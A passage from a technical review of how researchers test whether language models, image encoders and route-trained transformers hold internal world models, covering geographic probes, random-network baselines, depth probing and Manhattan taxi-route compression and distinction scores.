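The mean of the true positions is 60, and the squared distances from it add up to 15,400. The distance between the two countries accounts for 15,000 of this, and the positions of cities within their countries account for the other 400, or 2.6%. The country-average probe misses only the positions within countries, so its R² is 1 − 400/15,400 = 0.97. The second probe reverses the order of the cities within each country. Its squared errors add up to 1,600, and it still scores 0.90, about the same as Llama-2. The third gets the order and spacing of the cities within each country exactly right but shifts each country 30 degrees toward the other. Its squared errors add up to 5,400,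 for an R² of 0.65.

To compute the within-country correlation, we subtract each country's mean from the true positions and from the predictions, then correlate what is left. The true positions become −10, 0 and 10 in both countries. The second probe's predictions become 10, 0 and −10, which gives a correlation of −1, while the third probe's match the true positions exactly and give 1. The country-average probe's predictions all become 0, so its correlation is undefined and we score it as 0. This measure ignores where the countries are relative to each other, so the third probe would still score 1 if it put one country on top of the other. It therefore favours representations that encode the layout within each country, whereas pooled R² favours those that sort places into regions.

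Llama-2-7B's within-country correlations are low, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude on the slightly larger set of places that GloVe covers. When Barenholtz replaced each of the probe's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The differences the probe predicted between places in the same country therefore made its predictions less accurate overall.

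However, 0.35 is an unreliable measure of how much local geography the network contains. Training minimised the probe's pooled error, of which only 3% or 4% concerns positions within countries, so it put little weight on getting those positions right. Another of Barenholtz's experiments suggests that the network contains more local geography. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear function of the country label could predict, and trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe's within-country correlations were 0.55 and 0.53. Its pooled R² fell to almost zero, but even perfect coordinates would score no more than about 0.04 after their country averages were removed.

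Gurnee and Tegmark's other datasets support the same conclusion. A probe for Llama-2-7B trained only on places in the United States reached an R² of 0.80, a correlation of about 0.9. States may play the same role in this result as countries do in the world data, but Barenholtz didn't test the US places. For places within New York City, R² was only 0.22 to 0.36, even with the larger models. Gurnee and Tegmark guessed that the network places each location relative to reference points at several scales, from continents down to neighbourhoods. That would fit these results better than a single pair of coordinates, if the coarse scales are well developed and the fine ones much less so.

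For year of death, Barenholtz reports that a predictor given each figure's century scores 1.00, and that no representation orders figures well within centuries. That score needs careful interpretation because a century is just a rounded year, unlike a country, which is at least a separate fact about a place. Rounding to the century over a range of nearly 2,800 years was bound to give an almost perfect R², whatever the network contains.

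### Holding out countries and continents

If the probe learns the position of each country from its training labels, it should fail on countries it has never seen. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the training data. They scored the predictions by proximity error, which for Paris is the share of places whose predicted positions lie closer to the real Paris than the predicted position of Paris does. Random predictions score 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put an unseen country in roughly the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. They took this as weak evidence that the network has its own spatial layout and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that features for larger regions could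 produce the same result.

When Barenholtz left out whole continents, the pooled R² was negative for every representation, which is worse than always guessing the mean. Llama-2's fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. GloVe scored −0.52 and −0.89, and the article vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. With the Americas left out, half of Llama-2's longitude predictions for places there were wrong by more than 152 degrees.

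The failure counts against the idea that Llama-2 stores something like latitude and longitude along two straight directions, because a linear probe for those would also work on a continent missing from its training data. It counts less against a map in another form. Karkada and colleagues describe the geography in these models as a curved sheet, and a linear probe can fit one part of a curve well but be badly wrong beyond it, even if the whole curve is orderly. Without the Americas, the probe has very few examples from more than about 30 degrees west of Greenwich, so it has to extrapolate. The test is therefore biased towards flat maps. Leaving out a period with training data on both sides is an easier test, and Llama-2 did better on it. When Barenholtz left out the figures who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years for Llama-2 and 183 for GloVe.

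Testing on unseen regions instead of familiar ones can also reverse a ranking. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained language models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings. They gave each location either as coordinates written out in text or as a continuous code in which nearby places have similar values. Written coordinates did best at locations from the training data, where an exact string works as a label for a memorised description. The continuous code did better than written coordinates in regions left out of the training data.

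### Changing the activations

Static vectors can't provide causal evidence, as Barenholtz acknowledges, because a fixed vector has no later behaviour to change. Gurnee and Tegmark found some causal evidence by looking for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. When they fixed one "time neuron" at different values, Llama-2-7B changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book came out. When they set a "space neuron" to zero, the model got worse at predicting climate codes in articles about tropical places. Setting another space neuron to zero made it worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases like "one of the oldest cities in". The space neurons' effects concern regions and climates, so they don't show that the model uses more precise locations.

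Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *More than Correlation*. They gave GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, sentences that began with a city and ended "is located in the country of". At the twelfth layer, they adjusted the city's activations step by step so that a probe's prediction moved either towards the true coordinates or away from them. Moving the prediction away cut the model's accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero. Moving it closer raised accuracy by only 0.18 points, which Chen and colleagues suggest is because the model was already close to its best. But large edits in a harmful direction can break a network for many reasons, and the tiny gain adds little evidence that the model uses the coordinates to name the country.

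*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical analysis, notes that Chen and colleagues varied only the match with real geography. They didn't check whether disturbing some other structure, such as a grouping of cities by language, would do as much damage. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo's activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires and used a classifier to read the country from the last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and its neighbours fell, but not by enough to change the answer. This is better evidence that the direction of the edit matters. But the answer in both experiments is a country, so a network with only country features could respond the same way.

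### Objects in a sentence

A model has to remember the locations of cities from training, but Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied positions given in the input text. They gave Meta's Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes identified the relation with an accuracy of 1.00 at all three reported layers.

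Each sentence names the relation outright, so the probe may only be detecting the word "above". Static vectors would probably pass this test too, since each relation has its own words. Tehenan and colleagues also make a more interesting claim, that the network has a spatial layout. If it does, the activations for "above and to the right" should point in about the same direction as the sum of those for "above" and "right". They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the full space of 3,072 activations, the similarity averaged 0.40 over four diagonal relations. It rose to 0.99 after they reduced the space to the few directions in which the relations varied most. The reduction may well remove irrelevant differences between sentences, but it also makes close alignment much more likely by chance, so the score of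 0.99 depends partly on the space they used.

Tehenan and colleagues then added the direction for one relation to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The model gave the intended answer in 74.3% of cases. The rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front of" and 5% for "behind". They suspect that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens, but this doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, had the lowest rate.

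The marking rule only checked whether the answer contained the right word, which favours a network that stores relations as words, like the relation list for the flat. An edit that only makes the word "left" more likely would pass. A better test would ask a question whose answer changes with the layout but doesn't contain the word that the edit promotes. For example, if a text puts a cup to the right of a table and a lamp to the right of the cup, and an edit moves the cup to the left of the table, the test could ask whether the cup or the table is closer to a wall on the far left. Asking whether the lamp is left or right of the table would tell us little, because after the edit it could be on either side.

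## Reading object positions from image encoders

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into activations for other systems to use. Researchers probe encoders for object positions much as they probe language models for the locations of cities. With encoders, they can draw the test pictures themselves, so they know exactly what each one contains. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) used such pictures in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* to examine what a high probe score shows.

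Their test set, SVG-World, has 10,000 scenes that a program generates from random numbers. Twelve numbers set the left-right position and depth of four people and two animals, and eight more set the people's skin colour and the direction they face. The program draws every scene in two styles. In AquaWorld the animals are a dolphin and a turtle, and in WestWorld they are two horses.

The main encoder was DINOv3-B/16, which Meta trained on images without labels. Kutluozen and colleagues used half of the scenes to train linear probes to predict the 12 positions from the 768 activations that summarise the whole image. On the other half, the average R² was 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same network with random weights.

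Part of this gap comes from the probe's settings. Ridge regression penalises large weights, and a probe needs larger weights to read activations that vary less. The random encoders' activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained encoders', so the same penalty lowered their scores more. When Kutluozen and colleagues tuned the penalty for each encoder, the random encoder's R² doubled to 0.66, while DINOv3's rose only to 0.91. This shrank the gap from 0.55 to 0.25.

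### Why random networks score so well

A network with random weights still computes hundreds of different functions of the picture, and a weighted sum of enough functions can approximate almost any smooth quantity. Kutluozen and colleagues apply this classic result about random features to probes. They prove that, for k positions and d random features, a suitable linear probe has an average squared error of at most kB²C²/d, where B is the largest value a feature can take and C measures how complicated the positions are as functions of the picture. Doubling the number of features halves this limit, whether or not the network has learned anything.

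They checked the argument on simulated data with only two positions. A fixed set of 256 random cosine waves turned the positions into inputs for a small network. One version of the network kept its random weights. They trained two others to output the positions, one of them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With about 100 activations or more, the probe's R² was close to 1 for both the trained and random networks.

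### Three more scores

Kutluozen and colleagues call the usual probe score forward R² because it measures how well the activations predict the positions. They add three scores that can tell the trained and random networks apart.

Reverse predictivity turns the regression round and predicts the activations from the positions:

reverse R² = 1 − (variance of the activations that the positions leave unexplained) / (total variance of the activations)

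Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar developed this score to compare neural networks with macaque brains. In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), they found that the networks' activations explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses, but the neurons couldn't predict many of the networks' units. Between monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions. A low score is less surprising in SVG-World, where 12 numbers must explain 768 activations that also reflect skin colour and facing direction.

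Twelve positions can explain variation in at most 12 independent directions, so the ceiling for reverse R² is the share of the activations' variance that lies in their first 12 principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Suppose 12 of the 768 activations held the positions exactly and the other 756 held unrelated numbers with the same variance. Forward R² would be 1, and reverse R² would be only 12/768, or 0.016. But the ceiling would also be 0.016, so the positions would explain as much of the variance as they could.

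DINOv3's reverse R² was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the random network. In AquaWorld, DINOv3's reverse R² was 0.21, which is 0.35 of its 0.61 ceiling. The random network reached 0.05 of its ceiling.

Spectral concentration measures how much the strongest directions depend on object positions. The researchers rescale the first 12 principal components to equal variance, predict each one from the positions, and average the R² values. DINOv3 scored 0.26 and the random network scored 0.03.

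For the transfer score, Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe on one style and tested it on the other, after subtracting each style's average activations. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.46 for DINOv3 and 0.10 for the random network. The result depends heavily on the measure, because activations have different scales in the two styles. When they scored the transferred predictions by R², DINOv3 got −58.8. After they rescaled the predictions using half of the scenes in the new style, its R² was 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other.

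The simulation shows how the scores behave when the truth is known. The table gives the results with 1,024 activations. The last column gives the probe's scores on positions further from the centre than any in its training data, instead of its scores on a second style.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | R² outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
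| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | About 1 | 1.00 |
| Random | 1.00 | About 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The two trained networks output the positions equally accurately, but their reverse scores differ by 0.21. Reading a position from a direction with little variance requires large weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it pushes the positions into the directions with the most variance. The reverse score therefore depends partly on a training setting that doesn't affect accuracy.

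### Small and large encoders

Kutluozen and colleagues also compared three sizes of DINOv3, with 384, 768 and 1,024 activations. Each table cell gives the trained network's score, then the random network's, both with tuned penalties and averaged over the two styles. The last row gives the same scores for the pictures themselves, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Source of the activations | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Transfer (correlation) |
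|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 (small) | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B/16 (medium) | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L/16 (large) | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.166 | 0.42 | Not reported |

Forward R² rises from 0.855 in the small encoder to 0.914 in the large one, while reverse R² falls from 0.257 to 0.169. Which encoder is better depends on what the score is for. Forward R² favours the large encoder for an engineer who wants to read positions from the activations with a linear layer. Some of its lead may come from having more activations, though, since the random networks also improve with size, and the trained network's lead over the random one shrinks from 0.41 to 0.17. The transfer scores, which matter to an engineer who expects a new visual style, are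 almost tied.

Reverse R² is more useful for testing the claim that an encoder organises pictures mainly by position. A large encoder may also record more about colour, clothing and drawing style, which lowers its reverse score even if it loses no information about position. The fall from 0.257 to 0.169 therefore doesn't show that the large encoder records less about position. The score may also help to find the parts of a network that matter for behaviour. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, in the comparison with monkeys, the parts of the networks that aligned with the brain were also better at predicting human behaviour.

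The raw pixels scored higher than all three encoders on forward R² and on the share of the ceiling. This is probably because each person or animal in SVG-World moves only within its own lane, so a linear probe can locate it by giving each pixel in the lane a weight based on that pixel's position. Since a linear probe can read the positions directly from the pixels, a forward R² of 0.91 on these scenes is not evidence of a world model by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition.

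The lanes also remove the need to identify which object is which. In an earlier test set, two cartoon faces could appear anywhere and were labelled as the left and right face. R² stayed below about 0.45 for every property, even with the trained encoder. To read the left face's mouth, for example, a probe has to combine information about the mouth with the order of the faces. This resembles the problem with disc colour in Othello, where the answer was a product of two stored features.

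Kutluozen and colleagues consider transfer the strongest evidence that DINOv3 has learned something about position. With activations averaged over the image patches, its correlation exceeded the random network's by 0.41 within a style and 0.42 across styles. But transfer also has to be compared with a random baseline, because the random version of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, transferred almost as well as the trained one (0.31 against 0.34). For ResNet-50, an older type of image network, the random version did better than the trained one (0.46 against 0.27).

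### What the new scores favour

The new scores also have format biases. Suppose two networks each hold a position and an unrelated number in two activations. In the first network, both have a variance of 1. The second differs only in storing the position at a tenth of the size and multiplying it by ten in the next layer, so the two networks behave identically. Forward R² is 1 for both, but reverse R² is 0.50 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Reporting reverse R² as a share of its ceiling doesn't correct this, because the share still falls from 1 to 0.01. Spectral concentration is 0 for the second network, since its strongest direction holds only the unrelated number. Lee and Kondor's requirement that a probe should treat networks with identical behaviour alike would rule out such scores.

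Trained networks store some of the features they use in directions that account for little of the variance in their activations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to report two features, one easy and one hard, without errors on new data. Its last layer reads both features in the same way, yet the easy one accounts for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for about 5%. A feature that accounts for a large share of the variance can also be one that took little learning. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports the original experiment, in which a linear probe could read the easy feature from the untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

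Curved representations also score badly. Suppose an encoder stores the direction in which an object faces as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), and all directions are equally common. The activations determine θ exactly, but if the target is the angle as a number from −180 to 180 degrees, forward R² is 0.61 and reverse R² is 0.30. Both scores are 1 if the target is instead the pair (cos θ, sin θ).

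Kutluozen and colleagues found the same problem in 3D Shapes, a set of simple rendered scenes. DINOv3's reverse R² was 0.56 below the random network's when they coded cyclic properties as points on a circle, but 0.08 above it when they coded them as plain numbers. On dSprites, which shows single flat shapes, the random network had the higher reverse R² (0.61 against 0.09), although DINOv3 had the higher forward R² (0.42 against 0.16). The random network's activations varied mainly along one or two directions, which mostly followed simple properties of the shapes, so a network can get a high reverse score because it encodes little besides such properties.

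Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge these biases. They say that low scores rule out only a "linear world model", in which the chosen variables linearly account for most of the variance in the activations. They don't expect general-purpose encoders to meet this condition, since it makes sense for such encoders to represent many other things. The highest score for any trained encoder in their tests was 0.55 of the ceiling, reached by ResNet-50 on SVG-World.

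### Depth and 3D structure

Linear methods work best on changes like moving an object across a picture. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) tested how well linear maps capture the way changes to an image affect the activations of DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor. R² was 0.71 to 0.80 for shifts, about 0.44 for rotations within the image plane and 0.27 to 0.36 for rotations out of it. Good scores for positions in SVG-World are therefore weak evidence of how a linear probe would do on 3D structure.

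Camera pose (where a camera is and which way it points) is a clear example of a curved representation. In *SeeSE3* (2026), a linear readout of the change in pose between two views had an R² below 0 on DINOv2, while a nonlinear readout reached about 0.61. The paper attributes this to the activations for different poses lying on a curved surface. A linear readout works within a small region of the surface, but over a larger region its error depends on the curvature. The score also depended on the target, with an R² of −3.36 when the probe had to predict the camera's absolute pose instead of the change between views.

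In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) see no reason why encoders should represent 3D properties linearly or in a single layer, so their probe is a small nonlinear network that combines several of the encoder's layers to predict the depth of every pixel. On indoor photographs, its prediction was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 93% of pixels with DINOv2, 83% with the image generator Stable Diffusion and 52% with CLIP. CLIP's low score is hard to attribute to the limits of linear probes, although a different nonlinear probe might do better.

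They also tested whether activations stay consistent as the viewpoint changes, by matching each point in one image to the point with the most similar activations in another, which needs no probe. For objects turned by up to 30 degrees, about 91% of the matches were correct with both Stable Diffusion's best layer and DINOv2's last. For turns of 90 to 120 degrees, 11% were correct with Stable Diffusion and 32% with DINOv2. A good depth score on single images therefore doesn't guarantee that a model represents an object consistently across viewpoints.

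*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) takes the opposite approach and reads depth with a single linear layer, so that the score reflects the encoder rather than the probe. According to the paper, this readout requires activations that are smooth within a surface and change sharply at its edges. The paper's own encoder, LingBot-Vision, is trained to produce such activations, and its lead is largest on depth. The test can't show whether LingBot-Vision contains more information about depth or holds it in a form that suits a linear layer.

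*How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) defines 3D awareness as how well a probe of fixed size, trained on a fixed set of data, can recover 3D structure and camera motion. Fixing the probe size and data makes the comparison repeatable, but the ranking of models may still change with the size of the probe.

A nonlinear probe doesn't always score higher than a linear one. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained probes on 675 images to predict the average depth of each image patch from an encoder trained to classify images. At the eighth layer, the linear probe was off by 0.88 metres on average. A nonlinear probe with 257 times as many parameters was off by 0.95 metres, probably because it overfitted. On a random network, the linear probe was off by 1.12 metres.

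Sanghavi also removed from the activations the direction that the linear probe reads. This raised the probe's error by 49% to 165%, while removing a random direction usually changed it by less than 2%. Sanghavi takes this as evidence that a single direction holds nearly all the information about depth. But without that direction, the probe gives the same answer for every patch, so its error would have risen even if other directions also held information about depth. Training a new probe after the removal would be a fairer test.

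Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026), in *From Recovery to Drop-off*, used a nonlinear depth probe to compare a vision-language model with a version trained further to control a robot, training new probes after each change. At the last layer, the probe's depth estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the reference for 75% of pixels with the original model and 51% with the robot version. Deleting what one type of component had added in the last three layers raised the robot version's score to 58%, so some of the missing depth information was still available in earlier layers, and the later layers had made it harder to read. Hackett and colleagues don't use linear probes to compare the two models, because a linear probe's score depends on both how much depth information a model holds and how linearly it holds it.

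Both kinds of depth probe can use a patch's position in the image as a shortcut to its depth, because the bottom of a photograph of a room usually shows nearby floor. *What DINO saw* (2026) finds that linear probes can read this position from DINOv2's activations. Sanghavi suggests that the same cue explains why the random network did better than a constant guess, and El Banani and colleagues think that CLIP's depth maps reflect little more than rules of this kind.

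The scoring rule can also determine whether a probe appears to succeed. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) averaged each encoder's activations over the image and used linear probes to predict how two 3D structures differ. The probes' average error for each of the three components of the difference was about 1.3, compared with 2.3 for always guessing the mean, but they got all three components exactly right in at most 4.4% of cases. Averaging over the image discards much of the information about position, so these scores may understate what the encoders represent.

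## Testing a Manhattan street map through driving directions

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues introduced a test for world models that uses only a network's behaviour, so it needs no probe. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and used the driving directions these networks produced to judge whether they had learned the street map.

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A training sequence names the origin and the destination, lists the turns and finishes with an end marker. Vafa and colleagues made three training sets:

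- Shortest paths: 2.9 million routes, each the shortest way between the endpoints of a real taxi ride.
- Noisy shortest paths: 31 million routes that are shortest after random delays, which imitate traffic, have lengthened the streets.
- Random walks: 91 million routes that turn at random.

All three networks did very well on older measures. Their top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe could usually recover the taxi's current intersection from the last layer. When the shortest-path network planned routes between new pairs of intersections, 97% of the routes were the shortest possible.

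### Why legal next moves prove little

Vafa and colleagues show the weakness of next-move scoring with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. A program that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever the previous moves, holds no information about the board. Yet if each column has room for 1,000 disks, the program predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

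Telling two boards apart can take a very long sequence of moves. If two boards differ only in that one column holds 10 disks on the first and 20 on the second, both allow the same moves until someone has dropped 980 more disks into that column. The 981st is legal only on the first board.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, describes the general case for worlds with fixed rules and a finite number of states. Two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. A tester can therefore compare states by their legal continuations, without knowing how a network represents them.

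In the small flat from the introduction, the only legal move from either the kitchen or the bedroom is east. It leads from the kitchen into the hall and from the bedroom into the study. A next-move test can't distinguish the two rooms, but a two-move test can, because "east, north" is legal from the kitchen and not from the bedroom.

### Compression and distinction

The compression score measures whether a network treats two routes to the same state alike. Suppose two people start in the hall of the flat. One goes west, east and north, and the other goes north, west and east. Both end up in the study, so the same continuations are legal for both.

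Networks give almost every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted only if the network gives each move in it a probability above 0.01. If a network gives "west" a probability of 0.30 after the first route and 0.004 after the second, it accepts the move only after the first, and the pair of routes scores 0. A pair with no such mismatch scores 1, and the compression score is the average over many pairs.

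In Manhattan, a state is the current intersection together with the destination, which makes about 21 million states. For each pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues sample 30 complete continuations of the first route, then check every move in those continuations when they follow the second route instead.

The distinction scores, recall and precision, measure whether a network separates different states. The boundary between two states is the set of continuations that are legal from the first but not from the second, leaving out any that begin with a shorter continuation in the set. For the kitchen and the bedroom, the boundary up to four moves is "east, north" and "east, west, east, north". Recall is the share of this true boundary that the network accepts after a route to the kitchen and rejects after a route to the bedroom. Precision is the share of the network's boundary that is actually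 legal from the kitchen but not from the bedroom.

Suppose a network handles "east, north" correctly but accepts the longer continuation after both routes. Its recall is 1/2 and its precision is 1. If it also accepts "east, south" only after the kitchen route, its precision falls to 1/2, because that continuation is illegal from the kitchen.

The Connect-4 program shows why both kinds of score are necessary. It accepts the same moves after every history, so its compression is perfect, but its distinction recall is 0. The Manhattan networks had these scores:

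| Training routes | Legal next move | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network separates different states almost perfectly, yet it fails half of the compression tests.

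### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections and follows 6,400 generated routes. It adds a real street when one matches the turn and otherwise adds a made-up one, choosing the endpoint that keeps the rest of the route legal for longest. The random-walk network's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. For comparison, the researchers mislabelled random turns in correct routes, so that the share of routes with an error matched the network's. The map drawn from these routes looked much closer to the real one.

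The detour test sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a route to the destination. When the test forced the network's lowest-ranked legal turn with a probability of 1% at each step, the shortest-path network completed 66% of its rides, down from 99%. Its training routes average about 38 turns, so around 68% of rides of that length would have no detour. Almost any detour therefore seems to have made the ride fail. The random-walk network still completed 93% of its rides when the probability was 50%, and 51% when it was 75%.

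The same tests gave very different results for two Othello networks from the study that introduced Othello-GPT. The one trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction scores. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall, and only 5% of its games were valid when random detours were introduced with a probability of 10%. The first network's results show that a transformer can pass these tests, which is evidence that they are not simply too strict.

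### What the scores favour

Because the scores depend only on behaviour, a network gets the same credit for storing discs as "black" and "white" as for storing them as "mine" and "yours". Like the Othello probes, the scores don't distinguish one general rule from a set of narrow rules that produces the same moves. The format favours topological knowledge. In the flat, a door graph with a compass direction on each door would get full marks even though it holds no distances, but the coordinates of the rooms alone would not be enough, because they don't show where the doors are.

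The cut-off strongly affects the results. The table gives the scores from Vafa and colleagues' check, which used smaller samples than their main test.

| Cut-off | Random walks: compression | Random walks: recall | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
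| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

A high cut-off excludes legal moves that the network rates as unlikely, while a very low one admits illegal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network is incoherent at every cut-off, and no row is perfect. The random-walk network has the higher compression score in all four rows, but how far it falls short of a perfect score varies with the cut-off. At 0.0001 it scores 0.79 for compression and 0.97 for recall, which suggests a mostly correct map, whereas the main result of 0.50 suggests a half-correct one.

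They also tried other rules for accepting a move, such as accepting only the few most likely moves. The scores changed, but the random-walk network was again the best overall. The length of the continuations also affected the scores. With single-move continuations, the random-walk network's compression score was 100%.

The compression score is also all-or-nothing for each pair of routes, so a few errors in a map can lower the score a lot. If the 30 continuations average 40 moves, a pair has to pass 1,200 checks. If errors were independent, an error rate of 1 in 1,700 would make half of the pairs fail. Real errors tend to cluster, so the error rate behind a score of 0.50 is probably higher than that, but the score doesn't mean that half of the map is wrong.

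Requiring exact equivalence can penalise a sensible prediction. In the noisy data, a route that avoids an avenue is evidence of traffic there. A network that used this evidence would predict different turns after two routes to the same intersection, which would lower its score. This can't be the main reason for the low scores, because the plain shortest-path network has no traffic to infer and still scores only 0.10.

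Distinction recall has a related problem. A network that represented every street correctly but always took the shortest route would assign most legal detours a tiny probability, and so get a low recall score. The detour test avoids this because the tester imposes the bad turn and the network only has to continue from there.

### A faithful map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a much better map inside the random-walk network than its routes suggest. They averaged the activations for each intersection and identified the taxi's position by finding the closest average. For 99.6% of intersections, this worked at least 90% of the time. Linear probes also predicted which intersection a given turn would lead to, with 89% accuracy for starting intersections left out of the probes' training data.

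The network uses this map to choose turns. Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position to another intersection next to its destination, and the network chose the correct turn from the new position in 93% of 200 cases. When they used the activation directions for random intersections instead, the rate was 8%.

They trace the failures to how the network represents the taxi's position. Each layer has only 1,600 activations to represent more than 4,500 intersections, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become dominant, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. This happens mostly when the taxi has already made at least 60 turns and still has at least 20 to go. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training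 data and 5.4% of the positions in the map test, but they account for 57% of the rides that end in an illegal turn.

This weakens the evidence from the reconstructed map. The algorithm has to explain every illegal turn with a false street, so it can't distinguish a network with a wrong map from one that has a correct map but has lost track of its position. The comparison map can't distinguish them either, because its errors occur at random, while the network's errors cluster late in difficult rides.

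The compression score has the same ambiguity. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and could read the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. They then kept 60 pairs fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was up to 4 moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away, although the position at the end of the routes remained readable in 99.8% of cases. The score therefore depends heavily on the difficulty of the rest of the ride.

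When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the network's signal for the true position after every turn, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate in the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. Many failures remained, so the network may have problems other than losing its place. Their results also support the low scores of the other two networks, since only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17% in the noisy one met the 90% standard. The original probe, which had seemed to work well on both, measured accuracy over all positions on test routes instead of counting intersections.

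The random-walk network did poorly partly because it had too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that performance had not levelled off after one pass through the random walks. After six passes, a standard transformer scored 0.65 for compression and completed 85% of rides with frequent random detours. Their own method, which also trains a network to predict its next internal state, raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%.

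A low compression score doesn't reliably indicate that a network can't cope with detours. A network trained with another method in the comparison scored only 0.32 for compression but completed 87% of the detour rides, slightly more than the standard transformer. The effect of a training method on compression can also depend on the routes. Training a network to predict several turns at once left compression almost unchanged on Teoh and colleagues' random walks (0.64), but *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that it improved compression on shortest paths.

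### Testing only for illegal moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) object to Vafa and colleagues' standard, under which a network has recovered the world only if it accepts every legal continuation and no others. They point out that no method can be sure of learning this from examples alone, even for simple languages. They also call the probability cut-off ad hoc. They propose testing only soundness, meaning that the network's chosen move is always legal. This requires no cut-off and doesn't penalise a network that plays chess well for ignoring legal but bad moves.

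One study trained 24 chess networks and had a program play against each, always choosing the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The networks trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. But against one of these, a standard network trained on 10 million random games, the program forced an illegal move in 97% of games. Playing random legal moves against the same network forced one in 67% of games, and playing the moves it rated least likely, as in the adversarial detour test, did so in only 52%. A network that does well on the detour test may therefore still have serious gaps in its world model.

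Soundness is also biased towards networks that stay in familiar positions. A network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in just under 40% of games against the strongest attack. When the games began with 60 random moves, the figure rose to 86%. Training on good games had taught the network to concentrate on a few sensible moves, which hid its weakness in unfamiliar positions.

### Scoring a written chess board

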